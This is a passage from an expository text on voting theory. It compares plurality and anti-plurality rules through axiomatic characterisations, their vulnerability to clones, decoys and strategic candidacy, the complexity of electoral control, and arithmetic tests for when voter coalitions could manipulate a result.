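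Monotonicity, the idea that moving up a ballot should help a winner, needs careful wording in these theorems. If it meant only that a winner who moves up still wins, a rule that always elects everyone would satisfy every principle on both lists. Fioravanti and Endriss describe a stronger version, in which the candidate who moves up becomes the only winner. Neither plurality nor anti-plurality satisfies that version as worded. With four candidates, a tied winner who moves from third to second on a ballot gains no first place and loses no last place, so the tie remains under both rules. The theorems need a condition that both rules meet but that rules out always electing everyone.

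Baharad and Nitzan added an axiom called minimal veto to the four that characterise the scoring rules. Fioravanti and Endriss summarise it as giving every minority the power to veto a candidate. In the previous section's example, a single voter blocked the favourite of the other 99.

The short paper *Scoring rules* classifies these rules by the size of the smallest coalition that can veto a candidate whom everyone else ranks first. With three candidates, the formula in the previous section gives that size in the most favourable case. The coalition must contain at least half the voters under plurality and at least a third under Borda's rule, and a coalition of exactly that size can only force a tie. Under anti-plurality, one voter is enough. With four candidates, the axiom has to be more demanding, because the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) also lets a single voter block everyone else's favourite. For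 example, if 99 voters report A B C D and one reports B C D A, B beats A under this vector by 100 points to 99.

Plurality satisfies all of Baharad and Nitzan's axioms except minimal veto. Continuity is necessary here too. Breaking anti-plurality's ties by first-place counts gives a rule that violates continuity but keeps every veto, because breaking ties only removes winners.

A characterisation published in 2016 starts from welfare economics. Jeremy Bentham's "greatest happiness of the greatest number" leads to plurality if happiness means getting one's favourite. John Rawls's concern for the worst off suggests electing the candidate whom the fewest voters rank last, which is the anti-plurality rule. Both rules satisfy one of the characterisation's axioms, under which a voter can change their ranking without affecting the result as long as the candidates this voter would elect alone stay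 the same.

Plurality and anti-plurality differ on an axiom about elections with only one voter. The axiom requires any candidate who wins from a field of two or more to still win when another candidate enters. Plurality violates it because a voter who prefers y to z elects y from those two, but y loses if the voter's favourite, x, joins the race. Anti-plurality satisfies it because y is still ranked above z, so y is not last. Plurality satisfies all the other axioms on this list.

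### Anti-plurality from last places alone

Kurihara proved in *A simple characterization of the anti-plurality rule* (2018) that anti-plurality is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, bottoms-only and averseness. Bottoms-only means that the result depends only on whom each voter ranks last. Averseness means that when there is only one voter, that voter's last choice does not win. Kurihara's thesis, *Essays on individual and social choice theories with desirability*, states the theorem for a fixed set of candidates and a varying electorate, as in the proof of Sekiguchi's theorem above.

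With the ballots reversed, Sekiguchi's theorem would characterise the rule that elects the candidate with the most last places, so Kurihara's theorem needs its own proof, which is shorter.

If the only voter ranks x last, swapping the names of any two other candidates still leaves x last. By bottoms-only and neutrality, the other candidates therefore all win or all lose. By averseness, x does not win, so all the others do.

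Suppose first that some candidate has no last places. That candidate is among the winners when any one voter votes alone, so reinforcement applies as we add voters one at a time. The winners are then exactly the candidates whom nobody ranks last.

If every candidate has at least one last place, let v be the lowest last-place count. We can set aside v groups of voters, in each of which every candidate is ranked last by exactly one voter. By symmetry, each group elects every candidate. Among the remaining voters, only the candidates who started with v last places have none left, so they win. If no voters remain, all the candidates tie.

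In the reversed version of Profile 1 from the previous section, for example, 40 voters rank A last, 25 rank B last and 35 rank C last. Seventy-five of these voters can be divided into 25 groups of three, each with one veto against each candidate, so all three candidates tie in every group. The remaining 25 voters cast 15 vetoes against A and 10 against C, so B wins.

The two proofs differ because reinforcement applies only when two electorates share a winner. Under plurality, two one-voter electorates with different favourites elect {a} and {b}, which share no candidate, so the proof first has to establish what whole layers elect. Under anti-plurality with three or more candidates, two one-voter electorates with different last choices elect overlapping sets, since one elects everyone but a and the other everyone but b. Reinforcement can therefore combine single ballots directly.

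### Rules that fail just one axiom

Each axiom in Sekiguchi's and Kurihara's theorems is necessary, because some rule violates it but satisfies the other four. Most of the examples below come from Goto and from Fioravanti and Endriss.

| Axiom violated | Meets Sekiguchi's other four axioms | Meets Kurihara's other four axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Plurality, with one voter's ballot counted twice | Anti-plurality, with one voter's veto counted twice |
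| Neutrality | Plurality, with one candidate's first places counted twice | Anti-plurality, with one candidate's last places counted twice |
| Reinforcement | Plurality if the number of voters is odd; otherwise everyone with a first place wins | Everyone but the last choice for a lone voter; otherwise the anti-plurality winners and anyone with exactly one more veto |
| Tops-only or bottoms-only | Borda's rule | Plurality |
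| Faithfulness or averseness | Everyone always wins | Everyone always wins |

The violations of reinforcement are the least obvious. For the plurality variant, take two groups of three voters whose first-place counts for a, b and c are 2, 1, 0 and 2, 0, 1. Each group elects a, but the six voters together elect all three candidates. For the anti-plurality variant, take two groups of three voters, each with no vetoes against a, one against b and two against c. Each group elects both a and b. In the merged group, b has two vetoes and a has none, so a wins alone.

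Plurality appears in the right-hand column because it fails only one of Kurihara's axioms. With three or more candidates, anti-plurality fails two of Sekiguchi's axioms, tops-only and faithfulness. Averseness is weaker than faithfulness, so a rule that elects only the voter's favourite when there is only one voter also satisfies averseness.

Other theorems use axioms about manipulation. Campbell and Kelly (2016), in *A Strategy‐Proofness Characterization of Plurality Rule*, consider only profiles where one candidate has more first places than any other. They show that, with at least four voters and four candidates, plurality is the only non-dictatorial rule on these profiles that can elect every candidate and that no single voter can manipulate. As the first section explained, under either plurality or anti-plurality no single voter can replace one outright winner with another whom that voter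 truly prefers. Anti-plurality therefore has the same three properties on profiles where one candidate has the fewest last places, so the theorem doesn't give plurality an advantage over it.

Ikeda (2026) shows in *Worst-case Strategy-proofness* that when there are at least as many voters as candidates, anti-plurality is the only scoring rule with a fixed tie-breaking order that can protect against misreports by voters facing their worst possible result.

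### What the axioms justify

These theorems rely heavily on tops-only and bottoms-only. A ranking of ten candidates contains 45 pairwise comparisons. The first choice determines only nine of them, those between the favourite and each other candidate, and the last choice likewise determines only nine. It is unsurprising that a rule that must ignore the other 36 turns out to be plurality or anti-plurality. Fioravanti and Endriss regard tops-only as a purely technical property with no immediate normative appeal.

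If the ballot has room for only one name, the assumption discards no information, because voters have provided only that name. A rule that treats voters and candidates equally can then use only the number of times each name appears. Whether the names count for or against the candidates depends on the question voters are asked. The theorems do not determine whether voters should be asked for a best or a worst candidate.

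When voters submit rankings, the tops-only condition needs a justification. One, from Sato's *Informational requirements of social choice rules*, is that collecting and processing information takes time and staff and creates opportunities for error. Sato measures a rule's informational size by counting the different messages each voter might need to send and adding these counts over all voters. With m candidates, plurality and anti-plurality both need m messages per voter, one for each candidate. For five candidates that is 5 messages, compared with 120 for a full ranking.

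Sato proves that no anonymous and neutral rule whose result depends on the votes can have a smaller size. Any rule of this size must use the candidate each voter ranks in a particular place, which can be any place on the ballot but must be the same for every voter. One such rule elects the candidate with the most second places.

If the rule must also be monotonic, meaning here that a winner who moves up still wins, it can use only first places or only last places. Such a rule always elects at least the plurality winners if it uses first places, and at least the anti-plurality winners if it uses last places. Plurality and anti-plurality are therefore the most selective rules of their kinds. A rule that elects everyone with at least one first place uses no more information than plurality, but leaves most of the decision to the tie-break.

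If the rule must also be efficient, only the rules based on first places remain, and plurality is the most selective of them. Anti-plurality is not efficient because a dominated candidate can tie for the win, as the previous section showed. Sato notes that this may not matter if the aim is to find a set of satisfactory candidates. A candidate can be satisfactory even if everyone prefers another.

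Sato's argument derives tops-only from a practical concern instead of assuming it, but it gives that concern absolute priority. It excludes any rule that needs even one more message per voter, however much better the rule's results. Positive/negative voting, which subtracts last places from first places, needs 20 messages with five candidates, compared with 5 for plurality and 120 for full rankings. Kurihara has also characterised this rule, using axioms that include the requirement that a candidate with more last places than first places never wins. Sato's case is strongest when people count votes by hand. If voters already submit full rankings and a computer counts them, ignoring most of each ballot saves little.

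Fioravanti and Endriss motivate the focus on first places in another way, with an axiom called T-congruity. It requires that a losing candidate still lose after more voters join, none of whom rank that candidate first. Plurality is the only rule that satisfies T-congruity, faithfulness and the four axioms for the scoring rules.

T-congruity can have the awkward effect of making a Condorcet winner lose. Suppose three voters report a b c and two report b a c, and a wins. Two more voters then report c b a. They prefer b to a, but neither ranks b first, so b must still lose. Yet b now beats a by 4 to 3 and c by 5 to 2, which makes b the Condorcet winner.

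B-congruity, the corresponding axiom for anti-plurality, requires a winner to remain a winner when voters who do not rank that candidate last join the election. Suppose one voter reports a b c, another reports b c a, and b wins. If 98 more voters report a b c, b must still win, although 99 of the 100 voters now rank a first.

Reduction, the principle that dominated candidates should make no difference, supports plurality without assuming tops-only. Anyone who accepts it along with anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement has to accept plurality. The best comparable argument for anti-plurality uses minimal veto, which is harder to defend as a general principle, because few electorates would want one voter in a hundred to be able to block everyone else's favourite.

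### When voters leave candidates uncompared

All these theorems assume that every voter ranks every candidate. Fioravanti and Endriss allow partial orders, in which a voter may leave some pairs uncompared. In their example about six mobile apps, a user prefers Instagram to Facebook, Facebook to TikTok, and Gmail to Yahoo, but can't compare the social media apps with the email apps, or Uber with any other app.

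This ballot has no single first or last place. The top consists of the apps to which the user prefers nothing else: Instagram, Gmail and Uber. The bottom consists of the apps that the user prefers to nothing: TikTok, Yahoo and Uber. Plurality could then award points in several ways, for example:

| Rule | Instagram | Facebook | TikTok | Gmail | Yahoo | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point for each app in the top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
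| Top apps score one point for each app they beat | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus one point for each app in the bottom | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The rules in the first two rows both reduce to plurality when every voter submits a full ranking. The second then gives each voter's favourite m − 1 points, which has the same effect as giving one. Fioravanti and Endriss call the family of such extensions the Plurality Class. On each ballot, a rule in this class gives all candidates outside the top the same score, no candidate in the top a lower score, and at least one of them a higher score. A rule in the Anti-Plurality Class gives all candidates outside the bottom the same score, no candidate in the bottom a higher score, and at least one of them a lower score.

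The axioms for the Plurality Class are anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, continuity, T-congruity and a weaker form of faithfulness, which requires that when there is only one voter, every winner comes from the top of the ballot. For the Anti-Plurality Class, B-congruity replaces T-congruity, and a weaker form of averseness prevents a lone voter from electing every alternative at the bottom of the ballot, unless the voter has made no comparisons.

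Fioravanti and Endriss use a two-stage rule to show that continuity, which Ching, Sekiguchi and Kurihara did not need, is necessary again. The rule gives each candidate one point for every ballot that places it at the top, alone or tied, and selects the candidates with the most points. If any of these are alone at the top of at least one ballot, the rule keeps only those.

Suppose one voter has a alone at the top and another has b and c together. All three candidates get one point, and the second stage elects a. If any number of such pairs vote along with one extra voter who has b and c at the top, b and c win by one point. The rule therefore violates continuity, although it satisfies the other axioms for the Plurality Class. With full rankings, every plurality winner is alone at the top of some ballot, so the second stage never removes anyone and a rule of this kind does not contradict the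 earlier theorems.

Stronger axioms again narrow the choice to a single rule. The 2025 version of the paper used strong forms of tops-only and bottoms-only, and the latest version derives these properties from conditions with a clearer rationale. Under strong contraction, if a voter removes some candidates from the top of their ballot, only those candidates can lose their place among the winners. If the top stays the same, no winner can lose their place. Switching between two ballots with the same top therefore removes no winners in either direction, so both ballots must give the same winners and the rule is tops-only.

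The only possible rule that satisfies strong contraction, anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and the weaker form of faithfulness is plurality, which gives one point to every candidate in a voter's top group. Under strong expansion, a voter who adds candidates to the bottom group can harm only those candidates. If this principle replaces strong contraction, the only possible rule is anti-plurality, which subtracts one point from every candidate in a voter's bottom group. Neither theorem needs continuity.

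These rules treat uncompared candidates very differently. The user has expressed no opinion about Uber, yet the rule based on the top gives it as many points as Instagram, and the rule based on the bottom penalises it as much as TikTok. The difference disappears on approval ballots, where voters divide the candidates into those they approve of and those they don't. Every candidate is then in exactly one of the top and the bottom, so adding a point for the top has the same effect as subtracting one for the bottom. Both rules become approval voting, which elects the candidate with the most approvals.

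## Checking what happens when candidates are added or removed

Reduction concerns deleting dominated candidates, but other changes to the list of candidates also matter in practice. A party official or committee chair who influences the list can sometimes change the winner even when every voter is sincere. In the usual model, each voter ranks all the potential candidates and reports that ranking with the absent ones left out.

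A new candidate can take first and last places from the existing candidates but cannot give them any. Adding one can therefore lower but never raise the others' totals under plurality, and raise but never lower them under anti-plurality. When a candidate leaves, each of their first places passes to that voter's second choice, and each of their last places passes to the candidate that voter ranked second to last.

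### Clones

Two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, in either order. Suppose 100 voters choose among A, B and C, and then a clone of A, labelled A′, joins:

| | A | A′ | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First places before | 45 | – | 35 | 20 | A under plurality |
| First places after | 24 | 21 | 35 | 20 | B under plurality |
| Last places before | 30 | – | 45 | 25 | C under anti-plurality |
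| Last places after | 14 | 16 | 45 | 25 | A under anti-plurality |

Under plurality, the clones can split A's support and let B win, but only if A and A′ each attract at least 11 of A's 45 supporters. Otherwise, one of them keeps at least 35 first places. Under anti-plurality, the clones split the 30 vetoes against A, so one of them has at most 15. C has 25, so a clone wins however the voters rank the pair.

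Nicolaus Tideman, who introduced this notion of clones in 1987, had exploited vote splitting at age 12. According to *Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2014), he was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Under anti-plurality, the trick would have backfired. If the girls' 23 supporters all ranked him last, he would have received 23 vetoes whether or not Charlotte ran, while his own 13 supporters would have split their vetoes between Michelle and Charlotte.

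Elkind and colleagues work out when cloning can succeed, counting a tie for first place as a win. Under plurality, cloning the stronger rivals can work for any losing candidate with at least one first-place vote. In the example above, C can win if there are three versions of A and two of B, and each rival's supporters divide evenly among its versions. If voters order clones at random, the manipulator can bring the probability of success as close to 1 as they like by adding enough clones. It never reaches 1, because all of a rival's supporters might prefer the same version.

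Under anti-plurality, the manipulator clones their own favourite, and any loser can be made to win with certainty. If the favourite has v vetoes and the current winner has w, the number of versions needed, including the original, is

⌊v/(w + 1)⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With fewer versions, each could receive more than w vetoes. In the nine-voter profile from the first section, a has five vetoes and b has none, so six versions of a guarantee that at least one has no vetoes.

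The two rules therefore give parties opposite incentives. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) notes that under plurality, a party with less than two thirds of the voters needs to hold a primary and nominate a single candidate. If it nominated two, each might get less than a third of the votes and lose to a single opponent. Under anti-plurality, a party gains by nominating more candidates. Suppose 70 voters support party X, 30 support party Y, and everyone ranks their own party's candidates first. With one nominee each, X wins. If Y nominates three candidates, one of them gets at most 23 of the 70 vetoes from X's supporters, while X's nominee gets 30, so Y wins. X can respond by nominating more candidates too.

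No other scoring rule solves the problem in general. Goto considers clones where a fixed share p of the voters with each ranking prefer the original to the copy. If p is strictly between 0 and 1 and there can be four or more candidates, the only scoring rule that always keeps the same winners among the original candidates is the one that elects everyone. Plurality passes this test only when p = 1, the case in the previous section, and anti-plurality fails it for every p.

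### A candidate whom everyone ranks last

Suppose D joins the race and every voter ranks D last. The plurality result doesn't change, because no voter ranks D first. Under anti-plurality, D receives every veto and the other candidates tie with zero vetoes. In Profile 1 from the second section, anti-plurality elected B, the Condorcet winner. Once D joins, A, B and C tie, and alphabetical tie-breaking elects A, the Condorcet loser.

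*New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2013) calls a rule insensitive to bottom-ranked candidates if adding a newcomer whom every voter ranks last never changes the winner. It describes the property as extremely weak and notes that almost all common rules have it, but anti-plurality does not. Anti-plurality also violates reduction, which plurality satisfies, and D's entry is one of the simplest examples because every other candidate dominates D.

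A decoy can also target particular voters. Elkind and colleagues cite a 2010 *New York Times* report about a Republican operative who recruited drifters and homeless people to run as Green Party candidates and admitted that they might draw votes from the Democrats. Under anti-plurality, a useful decoy is a candidate whom the favourite's opponents dislike even more than the favourite. In the 100-voter example, if only the 30 voters who rank A last put D below A, A has no vetoes and wins.

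Removing unpopular candidates can matter just as much. Withdrawing a candidate whom no voter ranks first has no effect under plurality, but under anti-plurality every candidate who finishes behind the winner has at least one veto, which moves to someone else if that candidate withdraws.

### When a losing candidate withdraws

In *Mathematics and Voting*, Saari describes a department of 30 people choosing whom to hire. The first-place counts are A 9, B 8, C 7 and D 6. Before the department can make A an offer, C accepts another job. Two of C's supporters rank B next and five rank D next, so a new count would give D 11, B 10 and A 9, which reverses the order of the remaining three. With these ballots, the order of the remaining candidates reverses whenever any one or two candidates withdraw.

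With every ballot reversed, anti-plurality elects D, with 6 vetoes, but elects A if C withdraws.

Saari proved that if a ranking is chosen for the full set of candidates and another for every smaller group of two or more, even at random, some profile produces all of these rankings under plurality. *Scoring Rules over Subsets of Alternatives* (Kamwa and Merlin, 2014) states the same theorem for anti-plurality. With four candidates, this allows about 1.56 billion combinations, including ties. Borda's rule excludes some of them, including any in which the Condorcet loser comes first in the full field.

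The theorem establishes that these profiles exist, not that they are common. Kamwa and Merlin calculate how often the winner survives a withdrawal in large four-candidate elections under IC:

| Candidate who withdraws | Plurality or anti-plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Second place | 87.4% | 96.7% |
| Third place | 75.1% | 86.9% |
| Last place | 72.0% | 85.8% |
| Average | 78.2% | 89.8% |

The winner is safest when the runner-up withdraws, since that removes the closest rival. IC produces close races, so a winner with a clear lead should be more secure than these figures suggest. But the figures describe non-strategic withdrawals, and someone who can choose which candidate leaves will change the result more often.

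### Candidates who decide whether to run

Candidates may withdraw to help someone they prefer to the likely winner, which is called strategic candidacy. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton proved in 2001 that if a rule always elects a unanimous favourite and is not a dictatorship, then at some profile a candidate gains by withdrawing when everyone else runs. The theorem applies to plurality, but not directly to anti-plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order, because that rule can fail to elect a unanimous favourite.

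Lang and colleagues study whether there is a Nash equilibrium, a field in which no candidate can get a better result by changing their own decision to run or stay out. Each candidate wants to win but also has preferences about who wins otherwise. An equilibrium always exists with three potential candidates, but with four or more there may be none under either plurality or anti-plurality.

Their plurality example has 13 voters. Three report D C A B, two report B A C D and two report C B D A. The other six report A B C D, A C B D, A D B C, B C D A, D A B C and D B C A. Candidate B prefers A to D, while C prefers D to both A and B. The field can then go round in a circle:

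| Running | First places | Winner | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A 3, B 3, C 2, D 5 | D | B leaves so that A wins |
| A, C, D | A 5, C 3, D 5 | A, on the tie-break | C leaves so that D wins |
| A, D | A 5, D 8 | D | B returns and wins |
| A, B, D | A 3, B 5, D 5 | B, on the tie-break | C returns so that D wins |

With the preferences that Lang and colleagues give A and D, every other field is unstable too. By Saari's theorem, some other profile produces the same winners, field by field, under anti-plurality, so the same candidates would have no equilibrium under that rule either.

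Other rules do better when the number of voters is odd. Borda's rule always has an equilibrium with four candidates, but not always with five. Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins, always has one, however many candidates there are.

### Finding the right list

Researchers in electoral control study how hard it is for a chair to work out which candidates to add or remove. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard problems. In constructive control, the chair wants a particular candidate to win and may add, or delete, at most k others. In destructive control, the chair wants to stop a particular candidate from winning and may not delete that candidate.

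*Elections with Few Voters* (Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2014) reports that all four of these problems are NP-complete under both plurality and anti-plurality, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the election.

The rules differ when there are few voters and many candidates, as when a small hiring committee considers hundreds of applicants. Chen and colleagues show that the time needed to solve constructive control by deletion under plurality can rise steeply with the number of voters, but it grows as a power of the number of candidates that stays the same however many voters there are. Under anti-plurality, that power probably has to increase with the number of voters, so large fields are much harder to handle. Constructive control by adding candidates is hard in this sense under both rules, and destructive control is easier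 under both.

Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2012), in *The Complexity of Controlling Candidate-Sequential Elections*, study a chair who must make an irrevocable decision about each candidate as that candidate appears. Control in this setting can be even harder for some voting rules, but the paper gives polynomial-time algorithms for plurality.

Recent work checks which control problems have exactly the same solvable cases, since those problems do not need separate study. *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types* (2022) completed this comparison for plurality and anti-plurality. Chavrimootoo and colleagues have since proved that a constructive problem never has the same solvable cases as a destructive one under any voting rule. The two differ when there is only one candidate and the chair can change nothing, because exactly one of the two goals is already met.

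Computational difficulty does little to stop a chair from manipulating an ordinary election by choosing the candidates. The chair's main obstacle is usually finding out how people will vote. With ten candidates, only 512 possible lists include the chair's favourite, and a computer that knows the rankings can check them all almost instantly. For larger problems, *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) cites experiments in which computers often solved many computationally hard election problems efficiently on practical instances.

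### What a designer can do

A nomination threshold, such as a deposit or a minimum number of signatures, makes it harder to enter clones and decoys. It also keeps out serious candidates who lack money or organisation, and it gives whoever sets the threshold some control over who can run.

Excluding candidates who fall below a threshold of support works better under plurality than under anti-plurality. Under plurality, a newcomer who attracts s first places can take at most s from the leader, so a candidate with little support can only change a close race. Under anti-plurality, a candidate with no support can receive every veto. If a threshold removes the least popular candidates, the voters who vetoed them will veto someone else, so the choice of threshold can decide the winner.

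Limiting each party to one nominee stops parties from running clones under anti-plurality, though a party may still be able to recruit a sympathetic independent. The limit also leaves voters with less choice, because each party has to choose its nominee internally.

Another option under anti-plurality is to delete dominated candidates before counting. This removes a newcomer D if every voter ranks D last, but a single voter can prevent the deletion by ranking D first, since no candidate then dominates D. If the other 99 voters still rank D last, they all veto D, and the single voter decides which of the other candidates gets the only other veto.

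A designer can also choose a rule that satisfies independence of clones, under which adding or removing a clone never changes the result except to replace one clone with another. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, satisfies this condition, as do Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule, which are both based on head-to-head votes. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) shows how to modify any rule that treats candidates equally so that it meets a stronger condition. These rules need more than a single name from each voter, and the count is harder to follow.

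The protection is also limited because real candidates are rarely exact clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) measures how far two candidates are from being clones by the share of voters who do not rank them next to each other. With four or more candidates, instant-runoff voting, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule all lose their guarantee as soon as this share can be above zero. But in data from Scottish local elections, small deliberative juries and figure skating competitions, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one was to change the result.

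*Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) lets the voting rule use information about which candidates are allies. Allies can then run together even if some voters don't rank them next to each other, but someone has to decide which alliances to recognise.

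## Testing a set of ballots for a successful misreport

Voters can also change a result by misreporting their rankings while the list of candidates stays fixed. Given a full set of rankings, simple arithmetic is enough to tell whether any coalition could do this under plurality or anti-plurality. Both tests assume that the ballots are sincere, so they can show what a coalition could have gained by voting differently but cannot detect a misreport already in the ballots.

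Here, a is the winner, b is a rival, and p is the number of voters who prefer b to a. Only these p voters have a reason to help b. As in Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy's method, each test treats all of them as one coalition, and the profile is manipulable if any rival passes its test.

### The test for plurality

Write f(x) for the first-place count of candidate x. A coalition can make b win outright exactly when

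p > f(a).

None of the p voters ranks a first, so they cannot lower a's count. They help b most by putting b first on all p ballots. Nobody else ranks b first, so b then has exactly p first places and a has f(a). A third candidate cannot prevent b from winning if b beats a, because it started with at most f(a) first places and the misreport can only reduce that number.

The whole group doesn't have to misreport. Candidate b already has f(b) first places and needs f(a) + 1, so the smallest successful coalition has

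f(a) − f(b) + 1

members, all of whom prefer b to a but truly rank someone else first.

If at least half the voters rank a first, no rival can pass the test, because at most half the voters prefer any rival to a. Otherwise the answer depends on the lower places on the ballots, and the rival who can beat a is not always the runner-up. Pritchard and Wilson give an example in *Exact results on manipulability of positional voting rules* with four voters who report a b c, three who report b c a and two who report c a b. Candidate a wins with four first places to three for b and two for c. Only three voters prefer b to a, so b cannot win. Five prefer c to a, and c wins by 5 to 4 if the three b c a voters put c first.

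### The test for anti-plurality

Let v(x) be the number of vetoes against x. The p voters who prefer b to a do not rank b last, so they cannot lower b's count. They can help b only by raising the other candidates' counts, and b wins outright when every other candidate has at least v(b) + 1 vetoes.

Let u(c) be the number of vetoes against c from voters outside the group. The group must supply whatever is missing, which is max(0, v(b) + 1 − u(c)). Each member has one veto, so a coalition can make b win outright exactly when

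Σ max(0, v(b) + 1 − u(c)) ≤ p,

where the sum runs over every candidate c other than b. Members whose vetoes are not needed can rank any candidate except b last.

The winner's term in this sum is always v(b) + 1. Every voter who ranks a last prefers b to a and therefore belongs to the group, so a has no vetoes from outside it.

An example with eleven voters and four candidates shows how the sum works:

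| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | b | a | c | d |
| 2 | a | c | d | b |
| 2 | a | b | d | c |
| 1 | a | b | c | d |

Candidate a wins with no vetoes, while b has two, c has two and d has seven. For b to win outright, a, c and d must each receive at least three vetoes. The five voters outside the group give none to a, two to c and one to d, so the group must supply 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 vetoes, exactly one from each of its six members. Three members rank a last, one ranks c last and two keep d last, which gives b two vetoes and the other candidates three each.

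Only four of the six had to misreport. When b passes the test, the smallest successful coalition has

Σ max(0, v(b) + 1 − v(c))

members. This is the number of vetoes each candidate lacks at the sincere profile, added up over every candidate except b.

The test also puts a ceiling on b's own vetoes. If b is to win outright, b's v(b) vetoes and at least v(b) + 1 against each of the other m − 1 candidates must fit into the n vetoes available:

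m·v(b) + m − 1 ≤ n.

So b must start with fewer vetoes than the average, n/m. With 100 voters, the limit is 32 vetoes if there are three candidates and nine if there are ten. A rival above the limit cannot win outright even if nearly everyone prefers that rival to the winner. If the winner is the only candidate with fewer vetoes than average, the last-place counts alone show that no coalition can replace one outright winner with another.

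With three candidates, only voters with the ranking b a c can add vetoes to the winner, a, because everyone else who prefers b to a already ranks a last. Pritchard and Wilson prove that the size of the smallest coalition then equals the gap between v(b) and v(a). They count a tie with the winner as a success, so an outright win takes one more voter. With more candidates, they derive the same gap as an approximation for the runner-up in a large electorate.

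With a fixed tie-breaking order, b needs only to tie with any candidate the order places below b. Under plurality, the condition becomes p ≥ f(a) if the order places b above a. Under anti-plurality, the term for each candidate below b in the order no longer has the "+ 1".

Not every scoring rule has such a simple test, because a ballot cannot be divided. One of Pritchard and Wilson's examples uses the scores (4, 3, 0), with three voters who report b a c, one who reports a c b and one who reports c a b. Candidate a wins with 16 points to 12 for b and 7 for c. The three voters who prefer b already give b the maximum score, so they can only try to help b by changing who gets their three points for second place. Without those points, a and c have 7 each. At least two of the three voters must put the same candidate second, which gives that candidate at least 13 points, more than b's 12. If the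 voters could split their nine second-place points equally between a and c, each would have 11.5 and b would win. Pritchard and Wilson prove that under anti-plurality, whenever a coalition could succeed by dividing its ballots into fractions, it can also succeed with whole ballots.

### The two profiles of 100 voters

In Profile 1 from the second section, 40 voters report A B C, 35 report C B A and 25 report B C A. In Profile 2, 70 report A B C and 30 report B C A. The tests give these results:

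| Profile and rule | Winner | Rival | Result of the test | Smallest coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, plurality | A | C | 60 voters prefer C to A, and A has 40 first places | 6 |
| 1, plurality | A | B | 60 voters prefer B to A, and A has 40 first places | 16 |
| 1, anti-plurality | B | A or C | They start with 60 and 40 vetoes, and the limit is 32 | None |
| 2, plurality | A | B or C | 30 voters prefer each of them to A, and A has 70 first places | None |
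| 2, anti-plurality | B | A | A needs 31 + 31 = 62 vetoes against B and C, and 70 voters prefer A to B | 31 |
| 2, anti-plurality | B | C | Nobody prefers C to B | None |

Each rule can thus be manipulated at only one of the two profiles. In Profile 1, if six of the 25 voters with the ranking B C A put C first, C beats A in the plurality vote by 41 to 40, and these voters get their second choice instead of their last. If only five do so, A and C tie, and A wins by alphabetical order.

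Alternatively, 16 of C's supporters could put B first. That would elect B, the Condorcet winner, but more voters would have to abandon their favourite. Each camp would prefer the other to switch. If both switch at once, with six voters moving from B to C and 16 from C to B, then B has 35 first places, C has 25 and A still wins. The definition of manipulation does not cover such cases, because it assumes that everyone outside the coalition votes sincerely.

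A profile that is immune to misreports may still be vulnerable to counting errors. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, relate manipulation to the margin of victory, the smallest number of ballots, from any voters, that would have to be altered to change the winner. Auditors can use this margin to judge whether faulty software or hardware could have altered a result. If only outright wins count, the margin is 3 ballots for plurality in Profile 1 and 16 for anti-plurality in Profile 2, about half the smallest coalition in each case. An error can take first places from the winner or vetoes from a rival, which the rival's supporters cannot do. In the two immune cases, 21 wrong ballots would be enough to change the winner.

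### Dividing the vetoes

The members of a plurality coalition can all put b first, and extra members do no harm. In Profile 1, C wins whether six or all 25 of B's supporters switch, so an organiser who is unsure how many are needed can recruit as many as possible.

Under anti-plurality, the members have to divide their vetoes, and too many against one candidate can be as bad as too few. In Profile 2, the result depends on how many of A's 70 supporters put B last instead of C:

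| Supporters of A who put B last | Vetoes against A | Against B | Against C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 | B |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 | A, on the tie-break |
| 31 | 30 | 31 | 39 | A |
| 39 | 30 | 39 | 31 | A |
| 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 | A, on the tie-break |
| 41 | 30 | 41 | 29 | C |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 0 | C |

For A to win outright, between 31 and 39 of its 70 supporters must put B last. If more than 40 do so, C wins, which is the worst result for all 70. C is also dominated, since all 100 voters prefer B to C. With sincere ballots, a dominated candidate can win under anti-plurality only through a tie. Here, if all 70 follow the obvious strategy of putting A's strongest rival last, C wins outright with no vetoes.

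The number of ways the group can split its vetoes between B and C and still make A win depends on how many it has beyond the minimum. Here A needs 62 vetoes against its rivals and has 70 supporters. The eight extra vetoes allow nine different splits, with 31 to 39 vetoes against B and the rest against C. If 33 voters ranked A last instead of 30, leaving A with 67 supporters, A could win only on the tie-break, because an outright win would take 34 vetoes against each of B and C, or 68 in all.

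A's supporters could try to do without organising by each tossing a coin to decide whether to put B or C last. The number who put B last would then average 35. A would win outright about 72% of the time, or about 81% with ties going to A. In the remaining 19% of cases, B would still win half the time and C would win the other half.

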